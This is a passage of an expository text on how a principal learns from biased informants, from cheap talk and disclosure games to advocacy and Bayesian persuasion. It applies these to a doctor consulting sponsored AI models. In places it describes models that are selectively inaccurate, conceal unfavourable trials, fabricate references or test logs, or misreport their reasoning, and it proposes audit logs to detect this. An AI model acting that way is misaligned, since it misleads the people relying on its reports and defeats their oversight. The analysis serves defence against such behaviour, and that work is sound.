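Models can also report probabilities instead of recommendations. The obvious way to combine them is a linear average, which adds the probabilities and divides by their number. A geometric average multiplies the n probabilities and takes the nth root. It then does the same for the opposite outcome and rescales the two results so that they sum to 1. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The linear average is 50%. The geometric averages are 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 against, which rescale to 49% and 51%.

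The two methods give different results when new evidence arrives or when one forecaster takes an extreme position. In the table, the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of eradication.

| | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 50% | 49% |
| Average first, then update the average | 80% | 79% |
| Update each forecast first, then average | 75% | 79% |
| Original forecasts, with 20% replaced by 0.1% | 43% | 13% |

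Under linear averaging, the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the informants gave to that event. Linear averaging also preserves unanimity, and it is the only method that does both when there are more than two possible outcomes. However, the result depends on whether evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Elkin and Pettigrew are not sure that this is a fault, because a forecaster who expected the new evidence has earned more weight than one who did not. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that each informant must also carry the same weight on every question. The doctor cannot give one model more weight on side effects and another more weight on benefits without risking probabilities that do not sum correctly.

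Geometric averaging gives the same answer whichever step comes first, but the answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two forecasters both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the average treats heavy and light rain as separate outcomes, the combined chance of no rain comes out slightly above 50%. Geometric averaging also gives extreme forecasts great influence, as the last row of the table shows, and a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero. That makes it risky with a biased model, which could drag down the combined forecast for a rival's drug by reporting a tiny probability.

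Neither average is right when informants have separate evidence. Dietrich and List argue that if three models each reach 90% from different trials, the combined figure should be above 90%, because each trial adds support. They recommend multiplying the probabilities. For two outcomes that began at even odds, this is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, which gives odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or 99.9%. If all three models had read the same trial, 90% would be the right answer. The right formula therefore depends on whether the models share sources, which the doctor cannot tell from the three probabilities alone.

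### When accuracy is a choice

Every calculation in this section takes the informants' accuracy as given. That is reasonable for a thermometer or an honest colleague, but an informant with a stake in the decision can choose when to be accurate. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 40% of the time for the remaining fifth, whose prescriptions are worth most to its sponsor. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the doctor gives each recommendation a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. For the remaining fifth, the true ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, so the recommendation should make her less confident in the drug it names.

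She could keep separate records for different kinds of patient if she knew which kinds mattered to the sponsor. Even then, the records would describe how the model behaved before she began to use them. Once she treats recommendations of B as strong evidence and recommendations of A as weak, the sponsor has a reason to change the cases in which the model recommends each one, and the old ratios no longer apply. To judge how strong a report is as evidence, she has to work out what the informant gains by making it, given how she will respond.

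## Reports that cost nothing and cannot be checked

Suppose the doctor has settled on drug A and only has to choose the dose. She asks model A, whose sponsor earns more when doses are larger. The model's answer is cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener in her position can still learn.

### One informant with a known bias

Let θ be the best dose for this patient, as a share of the maximum dose. The model has access to θ, but the doctor knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As in the earlier dosing example, the doctor's loss from a dose a is (a − θ)², and the model's loss is (a − θ − b)². The bias b is 0.05, and the doctor knows this.

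The model cannot report θ exactly in equilibrium. If the doctor took its figure at face value, the model would add 0.05. If she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, the model would add 0.10. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the model in effect reports only which of several ranges contains θ. These coarse reports can be honest because the model cannot exaggerate slightly. To exaggerate at all, it has to report at least the next range up, which may lead to a dose that is too high even for the sponsor.

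The boundaries between the ranges follow from one condition. When the doctor hears a range, her expected loss is smallest if she prescribes its midpoint. At a boundary t, the model must be indifferent between the range below and the range above, or it would misreport some states close to t. It is indifferent when the dose it wants, t + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L and the upper one length M, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + M/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (M − L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

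M = L + 4b.

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three ranges of lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 fill the scale if x is about 0.133, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth range won't fit, because the four lengths would add up to more than 1.2. The doctor prescribes 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733, depending on which range the model reports. The top range covers more than half the scale, so she learns least from the model when it recommends what its sponsor wants.

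Within a range of length L, the doctor's expected loss is L²/12, and θ falls in that range with probability L. Summing L³/12 over the three ranges gives an expected loss of about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing. The same calculation gives these figures for other biases.

| Bias | Largest number of ranges | Doctor's expected loss | Her loss if the model sets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
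| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |

At each of these biases, the doctor would do better to let the model choose the dose than to ask for its advice. Her loss is b² every time if the model chooses, but larger if she relies on its advice, because its reports are imprecise. Letting the model choose works only if she commits to not overruling it, even when she knows that its dose is too high.

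The ranges in the table are the best she can hope for. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, and that wherever there is an equilibrium with several ranges, there is also one with fewer. It also describes a result by Watson (1996) that is more encouraging for a doctor who has examined the patient herself. If her observations are correlated with the expert's, and the expert does not know what she saw, there can even be an equilibrium in which the expert reveals everything.

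### Two informants who answer separately

Suppose the doctor consults a second model that is also biased toward doses 0.05 too high. She asks both privately and at the same time, and prescribes the lower of the two doses they name. If one model is truthful, the other can't raise the dose by exaggerating, and understating would move the dose further below its target. Neither gains by lying if the other is truthful, and when both are truthful the doctor learns θ exactly, however large the biases are. Battaglini (1999), in an early draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, credits this construction to Krishna and Morgan but points out that it is vulnerable to collusion. If the two models agree beforehand to add 0.05 to every figure, the doctor's rule produces exactly their target dose, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

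Informants with opposite biases need a different rule. Suppose model B belongs to an insurer that pays for the drug, and wants doses 0.05 too low. If the two models' figures differ, the doctor knows that one model lied but not which. To deter lying, she needs a dose that would leave the liar worse off, whichever model it is. If model A lied, it gains from any dose up to 0.10 above B's figure. If B lied, it gains from any dose up to 0.10 below A's. These ranges cover at most 0.20 of the scale, so there is always a dose outside both. Battaglini proved that, with opposite biases, full revelation is possible exactly when the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale.

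This equilibrium is fragile. Suppose model A reports 0.51 and model B reports 0.50. Model A, if it lied, would gain from any dose between 0.50 and 0.60, and model B, if it lied, from any dose between 0.41 and 0.51. To punish the 0.01 gap without knowing which model lied, the doctor has to prescribe 0.41 or less, or 0.60 or more, although both models reported a best dose of about 0.5. She can justify this only by believing that both figures are far from the truth. The theory allows this belief because truthful, error-free models never disagree, so Bayes' rule does not determine what she should conclude from conflicting reports.

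Battaglini tested such equilibria by giving each informant a tiny chance of having observed a random state instead of the true one. Disagreement can then be an honest mistake, and the doctor has to interpret it sensibly. When the informants report on a single quantity, no equilibrium in which both tell the truth survives this change, whatever their biases. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives. This matters for AI systems because even good medical models make mistakes. A doctor who treated every disagreement as a lie would often punish patients for honest errors.

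In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) studied two experts with identical interests who each choose a test before advising a decision-maker. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so conflicting reports show that someone lied but not who. Atakan and colleagues proved that when this is the test the experts would most like the decision-maker to hear about, she can always respond to conflicting reports in a way that deters lying, whatever the result was. In their example, the test leaves her either 30% or 60% confident in a claim. Conflicting reports leave her 40% confident, and she then takes a compromise action that the experts like less than the outcome of honest reporting. In the same example, the experts would not report truthfully on a test that settled the question completely. Cross-checking two sponsored models may therefore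 get honest answers from them, but only about things their sponsors were willing to reveal.

### Two informants who speak in turn

If one model receives the other's answer before giving its own, the rule of prescribing the lower dose stops working. The first model can add 0.05, and the second, which has the same goal, will match it.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two experts. Both experts know the state exactly, their biases are known, and they speak publicly one after the other. Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium fully reveals the state. They also proved that the decision-maker always gains by consulting both experts instead of one if their biases run in opposite directions, but never if they run in the same direction.

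One rule the doctor could follow shows how an opposed informant helps. Model A reports a dose first, and the doctor prescribes it unless the insurer's model B proposes one at least 0.10 lower, in which case she prescribes model B's figure. Suppose the best dose is 0.60 and model A reports that. Model B's preferred dose is 0.55, so it gains nothing by proposing 0.50, which is as far from 0.55 as 0.60 is. If model A reports 0.63 instead, model B can bring the dose down to 0.53, which is further from model A's preferred dose of 0.65 than the 0.60 it would have got by reporting truthfully.

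The rule fails near the bottom of the scale. If the best dose is 0 and model A reports 0.05, model B cannot propose a dose 0.10 lower, so model A gets exactly the dose it favors. The doctor cannot solve this by accepting smaller corrections, because model B would then also propose one when 0.05 really was the best dose.

If model B spoke first, the same problem would arise at the top of the scale instead. If A speaks, B answers and A replies, the exchange contains both orders. This gives some idea of why Krishna and Morgan found that allowing a rebuttal makes full revelation possible.

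Their conclusion about informants with the same bias assumes that each informant knows everything. When informants can be wrong, a second one with the same bias can still correct the first one's honest mistakes. Valsecchi describes a model by Austen-Smith (1993) in which two biased experts each receive an independent, imperfect signal. The experts reveal more when they speak in turn than when they speak simultaneously, and whether their biases are alike or opposed makes little difference. A doctor who consults two models from the same company may therefore learn something about their errors, but she should not expect either model to reveal the other's bias.

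### A decision with two dimensions

Most decisions involve more than one quantity, and this can change the result. The published version of Battaglini's paper (2002) shows that with two informants and two or more dimensions, full revelation is almost always possible, no matter how large the biases are.

Suppose the doctor has to choose a dose and a length of treatment. Model A's sponsor profits from larger doses but has no stake in the length. Model B belongs to a clinic that profits from longer treatment but has no stake in the dose. The doctor takes the dose from model B and the length from model A, and ignores everything else they tell her. Given that model B reports the dose truthfully, model A can affect only the length, where its interests match the doctor's. The same is true of model B and the dose. Neither gains by lying, although each still has an interest in changing the part of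 the decision that she took from the other.

The method also works when each model has a stake in both dimensions. Measure the dose in steps of 10 milligrams and the length in weeks, and assume that an error of one step costs everyone as much as an error of one week. Model A wants 2 steps and 1 week too much, while model B wants 1 step and 2 weeks too much. The doctor asks each model for a single number:

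- She asks model B for 2 × dose + length.
- She asks model A for dose + 2 × length.

If the best treatment is 4 steps for 3 weeks, model B should answer 11 and model A should answer 10. She can solve for the dose and the length from these two numbers.

If model A answers 13 instead, the doctor prescribes 3 steps for 5 weeks. Model A wants 6 steps for 4 weeks, and this decision is further from that than the honest outcome is (a distance of 3.2 against 2.2). If it answers 7, she prescribes 5 steps for 1 week, which is equally far from what it wants. Model B's answer has fixed 2 × dose + length, so model A can raise the dose only by shortening the treatment twice as much, or lower it only by lengthening the treatment twice as much. Given model A's bias, either change leaves it worse off. Each model can move the decision only along a line at right angles to its own bias, and the best point on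 that line for the model is also the best point for the doctor.

Both of these models are biased toward a higher dose and a greater length, but the method still works because the proportions of extra dose to extra length differ. It fails only if the two biases point in exactly the same direction or exactly opposite directions. The doctor has to know the direction of each bias to choose her questions, but not its size.

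Battaglini's method has two further advantages over punishing disagreement. The models answer different questions, so their answers cannot contradict each other, and the equilibrium still holds when there is a small chance of error. With quadratic losses like those in the example, the method also resists collusion in a limited sense. Once the doctor has fixed her questions, honest reporting is the models' only equilibrium, so at least one of them would gain by breaking any other agreement.

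Battaglini's motivating example was the 1977 American debate over the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups presented evidence about health and almost ignored the economy, while the car industry talked mainly about unemployment. These lobbies chose their own subjects, whereas in Battaglini's method the listener chooses for each informant a question on which it has nothing to gain.

### Limits on the two-question method

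Battaglini's published result assumes that any combination of values is possible. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, study cases where some combinations are impossible. Suppose a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser wants too much for education and the other too much for the military, so she asks each about the area the other favours. The best split is 50% for education, 40% for the military and 10% for healthcare. If the pro-education adviser truthfully says 40% for the military but the pro-military adviser says 70% for education, the two answers add up to 110%. The policymaker knows that at least one answer is false, but whether an adviser gains by lying depends on how she responds to impossible answers.

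In this example she could respond by spending everything on healthcare, which leaves nothing for either adviser's favourite. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation remains possible under arbitrarily large biases only when the set of possibilities contains a point like this, which is as far as possible in the direction opposite to each adviser's bias. Sets with smooth edges contain no such point unless both biases have the same direction. In a circle of radius 1, for example, advisers whose biases point in different directions will reveal everything only if neither bias is larger than 1.

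They then require, reasonably, that a tiny difference between what two advisers observed should not cause a large change in the decision. Under this requirement, full revelation is impossible in a two-dimensional space with a smooth edge whenever the two biases point in different directions, however small they are. But unless the biases are exactly opposed, and under mild further conditions, the two advisers still convey some information even when their biases are enormous, whereas a single adviser with a large bias usually conveys nothing.

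A different problem arises when an answer about one dimension is also evidence about the other. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) analyses this for a single informant. Suppose the doctor has only model A, which has no stake in the length of treatment, so she asks it only whether the treatment should be long or short. If patients who need longer treatment usually need higher doses as well, she will raise the dose when model A says "long", which gives it a reason to say "long" too often. An earlier working paper by Levy and Razin, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that when the conflict of interest is large enough, a single informant can influence the decision only under special assumptions that would fail if the set-up changed slightly.

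A second informant who knows the best dose exactly removes this problem, because the doctor then has no use for what the length suggests about the dose. If both informants make errors, the problem returns. The doctor wants to combine everything each informant knows about both quantities, but she has to restrict what each one can influence to keep it honest. Valsecchi reports that Battaglini (2004) found full revelation impossible for this reason when experts' observations contain independent noise, however many experts or dimensions there are. But according to Atakan and colleagues, Ambrus and Lu (2014) found equilibria arbitrarily close to full revelation with imperfect observers, if the range of possible states is large enough.

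### Informants whose bias is unknown

All these methods require the principal to know which way each informant leans. Even a small chance of bias rules out exact reports, because if the doctor would believe an unbiased model that stated the best dose, a biased model could state a higher dose and be believed too. Morgan and Stocken (2003) applied cheap-talk theory to stock analysts and the investors who rely on them. In a model by Sobel (1985), which Valsecchi describes, the adviser may be a friend or an enemy, the two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and the listener can check each report afterwards. The adviser then has a reason to build a reputation for truthfulness, so a run of accurate answers doesn't prove that the adviser is a friend.

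Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how a listener can protect herself when she knows nothing about the direction of her adviser's bias. With a known probability the adviser reports truthfully, and otherwise it may send any message. She wants the rule with the best guaranteed result. They prove that this rule always uses a *trust region*, a set of beliefs she is willing to adopt on the adviser's word. If a report would lead her to a belief inside the region, she accepts it. If not, she acts on the nearest belief at the region's edge.

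Suppose the doctor thinks two drugs are equally likely to be better, an honest model would know which one is, and there is an 80% chance that her model is honest. Her loss is the square of the error in her final probability. A dishonest model does the most damage by always naming the wrong drug, and her best protection is a trust region from 20% to 80%. When the model says it is certain that drug A is better, she should be 80% confident that it is. If the chance of honesty were 50% or less, the region would shrink to her prior belief and the model would be useless to her. Dworczak and Smolin derive similar thresholds for more general cases. The version of *Robust Trust* presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR adds that the listener gains nothing by committing to her rule in advance.

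This approach suits a principal who cannot find out who sponsors a model. But it covers only one adviser and assumes she knows how likely that adviser is to be honest. With two models, she would also need to know how likely it is that both are dishonest.

### Laboratory tests

In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested Battaglini's idea on 492 students at National Taiwan University. In the main games, the computer drew one of four states, each a combination of left or right with up or down. One or two senders saw the state and sent recommendations to a receiver, who chose one of four actions. The receiver earned 50 points for matching the state. The senders always preferred some other action, but their payoffs supported an equilibrium in which one sender revealed left or right and the other revealed up or down. Each student played 50 rounds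 with changing partners, and the analysis used the last 30.

| Game | How often receivers matched the state |
|---|---|
| One sender | 39% |
| Two senders | 48% |
| One sender, sharing one dimension of the receiver's best action in every state | 45% |
| Two senders, each sharing one dimension of the receiver's best action in every state | 73% |
| Two senders as in the 48% game, each able to send only two messages, about one dimension | 84% |

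Guessing would have given 25%. Adding a second sender helped in both comparisons, but it helped far more when each sender's favourite action agreed with the receiver's on one dimension in every state. In that game, receivers filtered the advice much as the theory predicts. Even when one sender recommended "right, up" and the other "left, down", receivers took "right" from the first and "down" from the second 80% of the time.

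In the 48% game, each sender had one state in which his favourite action differed from the receiver's on both dimensions. In his state, the first sender recommended his own favourite 47% of the time and the receiver's best action only 26% of the time. In equilibrium the lie should have earned him nothing. But receivers did not punish contradictions consistently, and judging by their actual responses, the lie earned about 18 points on average, compared with about 22 for the truth.

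The largest improvement came from limiting what senders could say. The 84% game had the same payoffs as the 48% game, but one sender could say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down". A doctor could impose a similar limit by asking each model one narrow question and refusing any overall recommendation. She would have to work out the right question for each model, which the experiment's designers had already done for each sender.

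Lai and colleagues also tested the problem Ambrus and Takahashi identified. They removed one of the four states from the game in which communication had succeeded 84% of the time, so that one pair of messages now described a state that could not occur. To keep the senders honest, receivers would have had to answer that pair with "left, up" at least 80% of the time, even though neither message pointed to it. Receivers did so less often, and successful communication fell to 50%. Equilibria that rely on strange reactions to conflicting reports seem to fail with real people as well as in theory.

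These results come from only four sessions of each game, and the students could see everybody's payoffs on their screens. Vespa and Wilson ran an independent experiment with a richer set of states, represented as positions on circles. As Lai and colleagues describe it, full revelation was possible, but revelation was usually partial. Senders exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret their messages.

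## Evidence that can be checked but withheld

Suppose that model A can show the doctor a genuine trial of its sponsor's drug, instead of just making claims the doctor cannot check. It can withhold the trial but cannot alter it. Under the right conditions, even a single strongly biased informant will then reveal all its evidence.

### Why silence looks bad

Suppose drug A improves a patient's health by 10, 4 or 1 points, and the doctor thinks each figure equally likely. A trial has shown which figure is correct, and she knows that model A has the result. She will prescribe the drug more often if her estimate is higher, so the highest possible estimate best serves the model's interest.

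1. If the model never showed the trial, she would go by the average, which is 5. A model with a 10-point trial would do better to show it.
2. Silence then means that the trial found 4 points or 1, so her estimate after silence falls to 2.5. A model with a 4-point trial now gains by showing it too, although 4 is below the original average.
3. Only a model with a 1-point trial still has a reason to stay silent. Silence therefore means 1 point, and hiding the trial gains nothing.

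Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman and a buyer, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate is never lower than the full evidence supports. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can never be too high either.

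Vague statements fail for the same reason. If the salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a sceptical buyer assumes that the product barely meets it.

### When silence has another explanation

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In practice, model A may not have found any trial, and it cannot prove that it found nothing. If there is a 40% chance that it has no trial, then in equilibrium it shows a 10-point or 4-point trial but hides a 1-point trial, and the doctor's estimate after silence is about 3.7. If the chance is 60%, the model also hides a 4-point trial, and her estimate after silence is about 4.2. The model can therefore hide more when the doctor thinks it is less likely to have a trial.

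Disclosure can also hurt a company in other ways. It may have to pay lawyers to review and redact documents, or its rivals may learn something from them. Suppose the doctor knows that model A has the trial, but showing it hurts the sponsor as much as a 2-point drop in her estimate. If she takes silence to mean a 1-point trial, a 4-point trial is worth showing, because 4 − 2 is more than 1. If she takes silence to mean either 4 points or 1, her estimate after silence is 2.5, and a 4-point trial is not worth showing. Each interpretation of silence gives an equilibrium, so what she learns depends partly on which one she has come to use.

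Scepticism also requires knowing that something is missing. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. This buyer knows how many facts there are, but a doctor who has never heard that a drug can harm the kidneys will not notice that model A has left out that risk.

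The doctor can reduce this problem by specifying the form of the answer in advance, as the request for a comparison table did in Maier and colleagues' flight-booking test. In a table, an omission leaves a visible gap. She could ask for a table showing the result of every trial listed in a public register for each drug, and treat a blank cell as a sign of an unfavourable result.

### Rivals in place of scepticism

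Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between informants brings out all the relevant evidence. They found that a sophisticated principal who knows which facts matter and what the informants want may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a principal without this knowledge, but it can make up for her lack of knowledge and of scepticism if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

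For example, a doctor might believe any trial she sees and draw no conclusion from silence. Model B then gains by showing her the trial that corrects her if she overrates drug A, and model A gains by doing so if she underrates it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, the truth is fully revealed if, whatever it is, some informant has an interest in revealing it.

Two sponsored models can easily fail this condition. Suppose new drugs A and B share a side effect that an old, cheap treatment does not have. Neither sponsor gains if the doctor finds out, so neither model has a reason to mention it. Consulting the insurer's model as well could help, because the insurer would prefer the cheap treatment. The doctor should therefore choose informants by asking who would benefit if she learned each fact she might be missing, not just by whether they disagree about A and B.

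The argument also assumes that the informant who would benefit from a fact has it. Suppose both models could use the same trial, but either may have failed to find it. When neither shows anything, the doctor must consider that model B may be withholding a trial that favours drug A, so model A's silence harms its sponsor less than it would if the doctor had consulted model A alone. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove that in this situation two opposed informants each disclose less than they would alone, even when disclosure is free. For some decisions, the doctor would do better to consult only one model.

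### How one informant's disclosure affects another's

Kartik and colleagues mainly study informants who may each have separate evidence, such as different trials, or none. If neither disclosing nor concealing costs anything, each informant discloses exactly what it would disclose alone. The doctor still benefits from a second informant, because she sees more evidence. Costs change this, in a direction that depends on whether disclosure or concealment is costly.

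Suppose model A has evidence that should make the doctor 70% confident in drug A, while silence would leave her at 40%. Disclosure is a burden that the model accepts only for a gain of more than 25 points, so it discloses to gain 30. Now add an informant that has a 50% chance of revealing which drug is better. Model A estimates a 70% chance that the answer will favour drug A. If it stays silent, it therefore expects her confidence to average 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%. Disclosure now gains only 15 points, so the model withholds the evidence. When disclosure is burdensome, each informant discloses less if the others disclose more.

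The opposite happens when hiding evidence is penalized. Suppose model A's evidence should leave the doctor's estimate at 30%, silence would leave it at 45%, and the expected penalty for hiding the evidence is 10 points. If model A is the only informant, it hides the evidence because the 15-point gain exceeds the penalty. With the other informant present, it expects silence to leave her estimate at 37.5% on average. Hiding the evidence would then gain only 7.5 points, less than the penalty, so the model discloses it.

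Both effects occur whether the informants' biases are alike or opposed. Without costs, or with a cost of concealment, another informant always helps the principal. With a cost of disclosure, another informant can make her worse off, even if the two have opposed biases. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, the principal's expected squared error is 0.25 with no information, 0.1864 with one informant, and 0.19 with two opposed ones. The difference between one and two informants is tiny, but most people would expect adding a rival to help.

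A hospital that consults several models could penalize withholding by auditing a sample of cases for evidence that a model found but left out, and dropping any provider whose model did this often. Regulators already penalize companies for withholding information. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that the American road safety agency fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims.

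### One neutral investigator or two advocates

So far the informants have started with their evidence, but someone has to look for it. A hospital could ask one neutral model to search for evidence on both drugs, or give each drug its own advocate. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best-known case for using advocates. According to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), that case depends on the difficulty of rewarding people for information. A decision is easier to verify than what an investigator found, so rewards usually depend on the decision.

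Suppose the hospital will switch from its existing treatment to drug A or drug B if it sees evidence for one and not the other. Each search costs 1 unit and has a 60% chance of finding evidence. If the hospital rewards a neutral investigator whenever it switches, searching on one drug gives the investigator a 60% chance of the reward. Searching on both lowers the chance to 48%, because evidence for both drugs cancels out. The investigator will stop after one search, however large the reward. A reward for keeping the existing treatment would not help, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

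Now suppose each advocate earns a reward only if the hospital chooses its drug. If both search, each has a 24% chance of being the only one to find evidence. A reward of about 4.2 units is enough to make both search.

Beniers and colleagues add that once drug A's advocate has found evidence, drug B's advocate can do no better than restore the existing treatment, so it will give up unless the hospital rewards that outcome too. If the advocates search one after the other, the hospital can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found. This avoids rewarding them more than necessary, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

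This argument for advocates is weaker when a computer can check the evidence. A developer could then train one model with a reward of about 1.7 units for each valid finding, whichever drug the finding favoured, and the model would search for evidence on both drugs.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, gives an argument for advocates that does not depend on how hard they search. He compares hearing two opposed parties with having an arbitrator investigate alone, where the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Hearing the two parties still works better, because the arbitrator can then place the burden of proof on one side.

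For example, suppose model A has a 90% chance of finding proof of which drug is better and model B has a 30% chance. Each shows the proof only if it favours its sponsor's drug. If neither shows proof, the doctor should be 87.5% confident in drug B, because model A would probably have found proof if drug A were better. If she chooses drug B whenever neither model shows proof, she will be wrong in only 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator with a 60% chance of finding the proof would leave her guessing in the other 40% of cases, so she would be wrong 20% of the time. If models A and B each had a 60% chance too, she would be wrong just as often with them as with the neutral investigator.

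One objection to using advocates is that they hide evidence that hurts their case. While searching for evidence in favour of drug A, its advocate may come across a trial that favours drug B. If drug A's advocate hides the trial and drug B's advocate misses it, the doctor never learns of it. A neutral investigator would have less reason to hide the trial.

Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, argue that a biased informant may search only because it is free to conceal what it finds. Suppose model A's search is equally likely to raise the doctor's confidence from 50% to 70% or lower it to 30%. If the model has to report every result, her confidence will average 50% whether it searches or not, so it has no reason to search. If it can hide bad results, and she expects it to find something half the time, her confidence falls to 43% when it reports nothing. The model then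 has a reason to search, because her confidence will average 50% if it does and will always be 43% if it never does. Xu and Suen cite a 2009 paper by Dahm and colleagues on the same problem in medicine, where forcing drug companies to disclose their trial results can deter them from running trials.

Xu and Suen also find that a rival can make an informant search less for evidence. Each informant has less influence when the doctor also hears from another, so it gains less from finding evidence. The doctor can end up worse off with two biased informants than with one. They add that Shin's result is partly due to comparing two sources of information with one.

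*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who want the same thing as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. The more an adviser disagrees with her, the harder it searches and the less it reveals of what it finds. The best adviser for her still disagrees with her somewhat. Together, these papers support using advocates when searching takes a lot of effort and it is hard to reward advisers directly for evidence. They support using a neutral investigator when searching takes little effort and concealment is the greater danger. Both conditions may often hold for AI systems that can read thousands of trials in an hour.

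### Which AI outputs can be checked

An AI system's output is checkable evidence only if the principal, or a tool she controls, can check it. Three kinds of output can meet this standard, but each leaves some question unresolved.

| Output | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run it through a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step | Whether the formal statement means what the user thinks it means |
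| Running code | Run it on data the user has chosen | How it behaves on other data |
| Quotation | Find the words in the original document | What the rest of the document says |

A proof could establish that a dosing program never exceeds the safe maximum, provided somebody has stated that maximum correctly, but no proof can establish which drug suits a patient. Code is more useful to the doctor, because if model A analyses public trial data, the hospital can download its own copy of the data and rerun the code.

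Other outputs look like evidence but are only claims. Models sometimes invent references, so a reference is a claim until somebody looks it up. A test log pasted into an answer is also a claim, because the model could have written it without running the test. So is a model's account of its own reasoning, because the doctor cannot see whether that reasoning produced the answer. If a second model says that it has verified a quotation, that is another claim for her to assess.

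Genuine evidence can be weak if the model chose it from many results. Suppose an analysis has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if drug A works and a 5% chance if it does not. A single finding of benefit then has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the model ran 20 independent analyses and showed only one that found a benefit, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because at least one analysis would almost certainly find a benefit if the drug works, and would do so 64% of the time if it does not. The doctor could still be misled after rerunning the analysis and getting the same result.

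People can rarely prove that they did not find something, but a hospital that runs a model on its own computers can record every document the model opens and every analysis it runs. The hospital's software has to make the record, because a record written by the model would be just another claim from the model. The doctor can then see whether the model found an unfavourable trial and left it out, which comes close to Milgrom's assumption that the buyer can detect withholding. The record would not cover what the model learned in training, so she should ask it to retrieve the trials rather than answer from memory.

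## Competing informants whose answering policies are fixed in advance

A provider that deploys a model has committed to an answering policy, whereas an informant that sends cheap talk has not. This commitment makes the model's reports more believable, but it also lets the provider choose in advance how much the doctor will learn.

### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and she will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what kind of investigation to run, and the law requires him to report its full result. The judge would always acquit without an investigation, and would convict 30% of the time with one that always revealed the truth.

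The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees this result is exactly 50% confident of guilt, so she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in all, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge gains nothing from this, because the prosecutor gives her just enough information to make her willing to convict. She would be right about 70 of 100 defendants if she acquitted everybody, and she is also right about 70 if she follows the investigation, correctly convicting 30 and correctly acquitting 40.

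Model A's provider can treat the doctor in a similar way. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient, for whom drug A is better than drug B by d = 8, 3, −3 and −8 points. We score a prescription of drug A as d and a prescription of drug B as 0, so a doctor who always knew d would average (8 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.75 points per patient. The provider can deploy a policy that recommends drug A for the first three kinds. Drug A is better by 2.67 points on average among these patients, so the doctor follows the advice and averages 2 points. As before, the sponsor's interest is worth five points to the provider, so the provider favours drug A for the same three kinds and gets the prescription it favours for every patient.

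### When rivals reveal more

Adding a second informant does not always help. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies that each decide whether to reveal how well its own drug works for each consumer. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well. Half of consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well. The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from company 1, followed by the share who buy from company 2.

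| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

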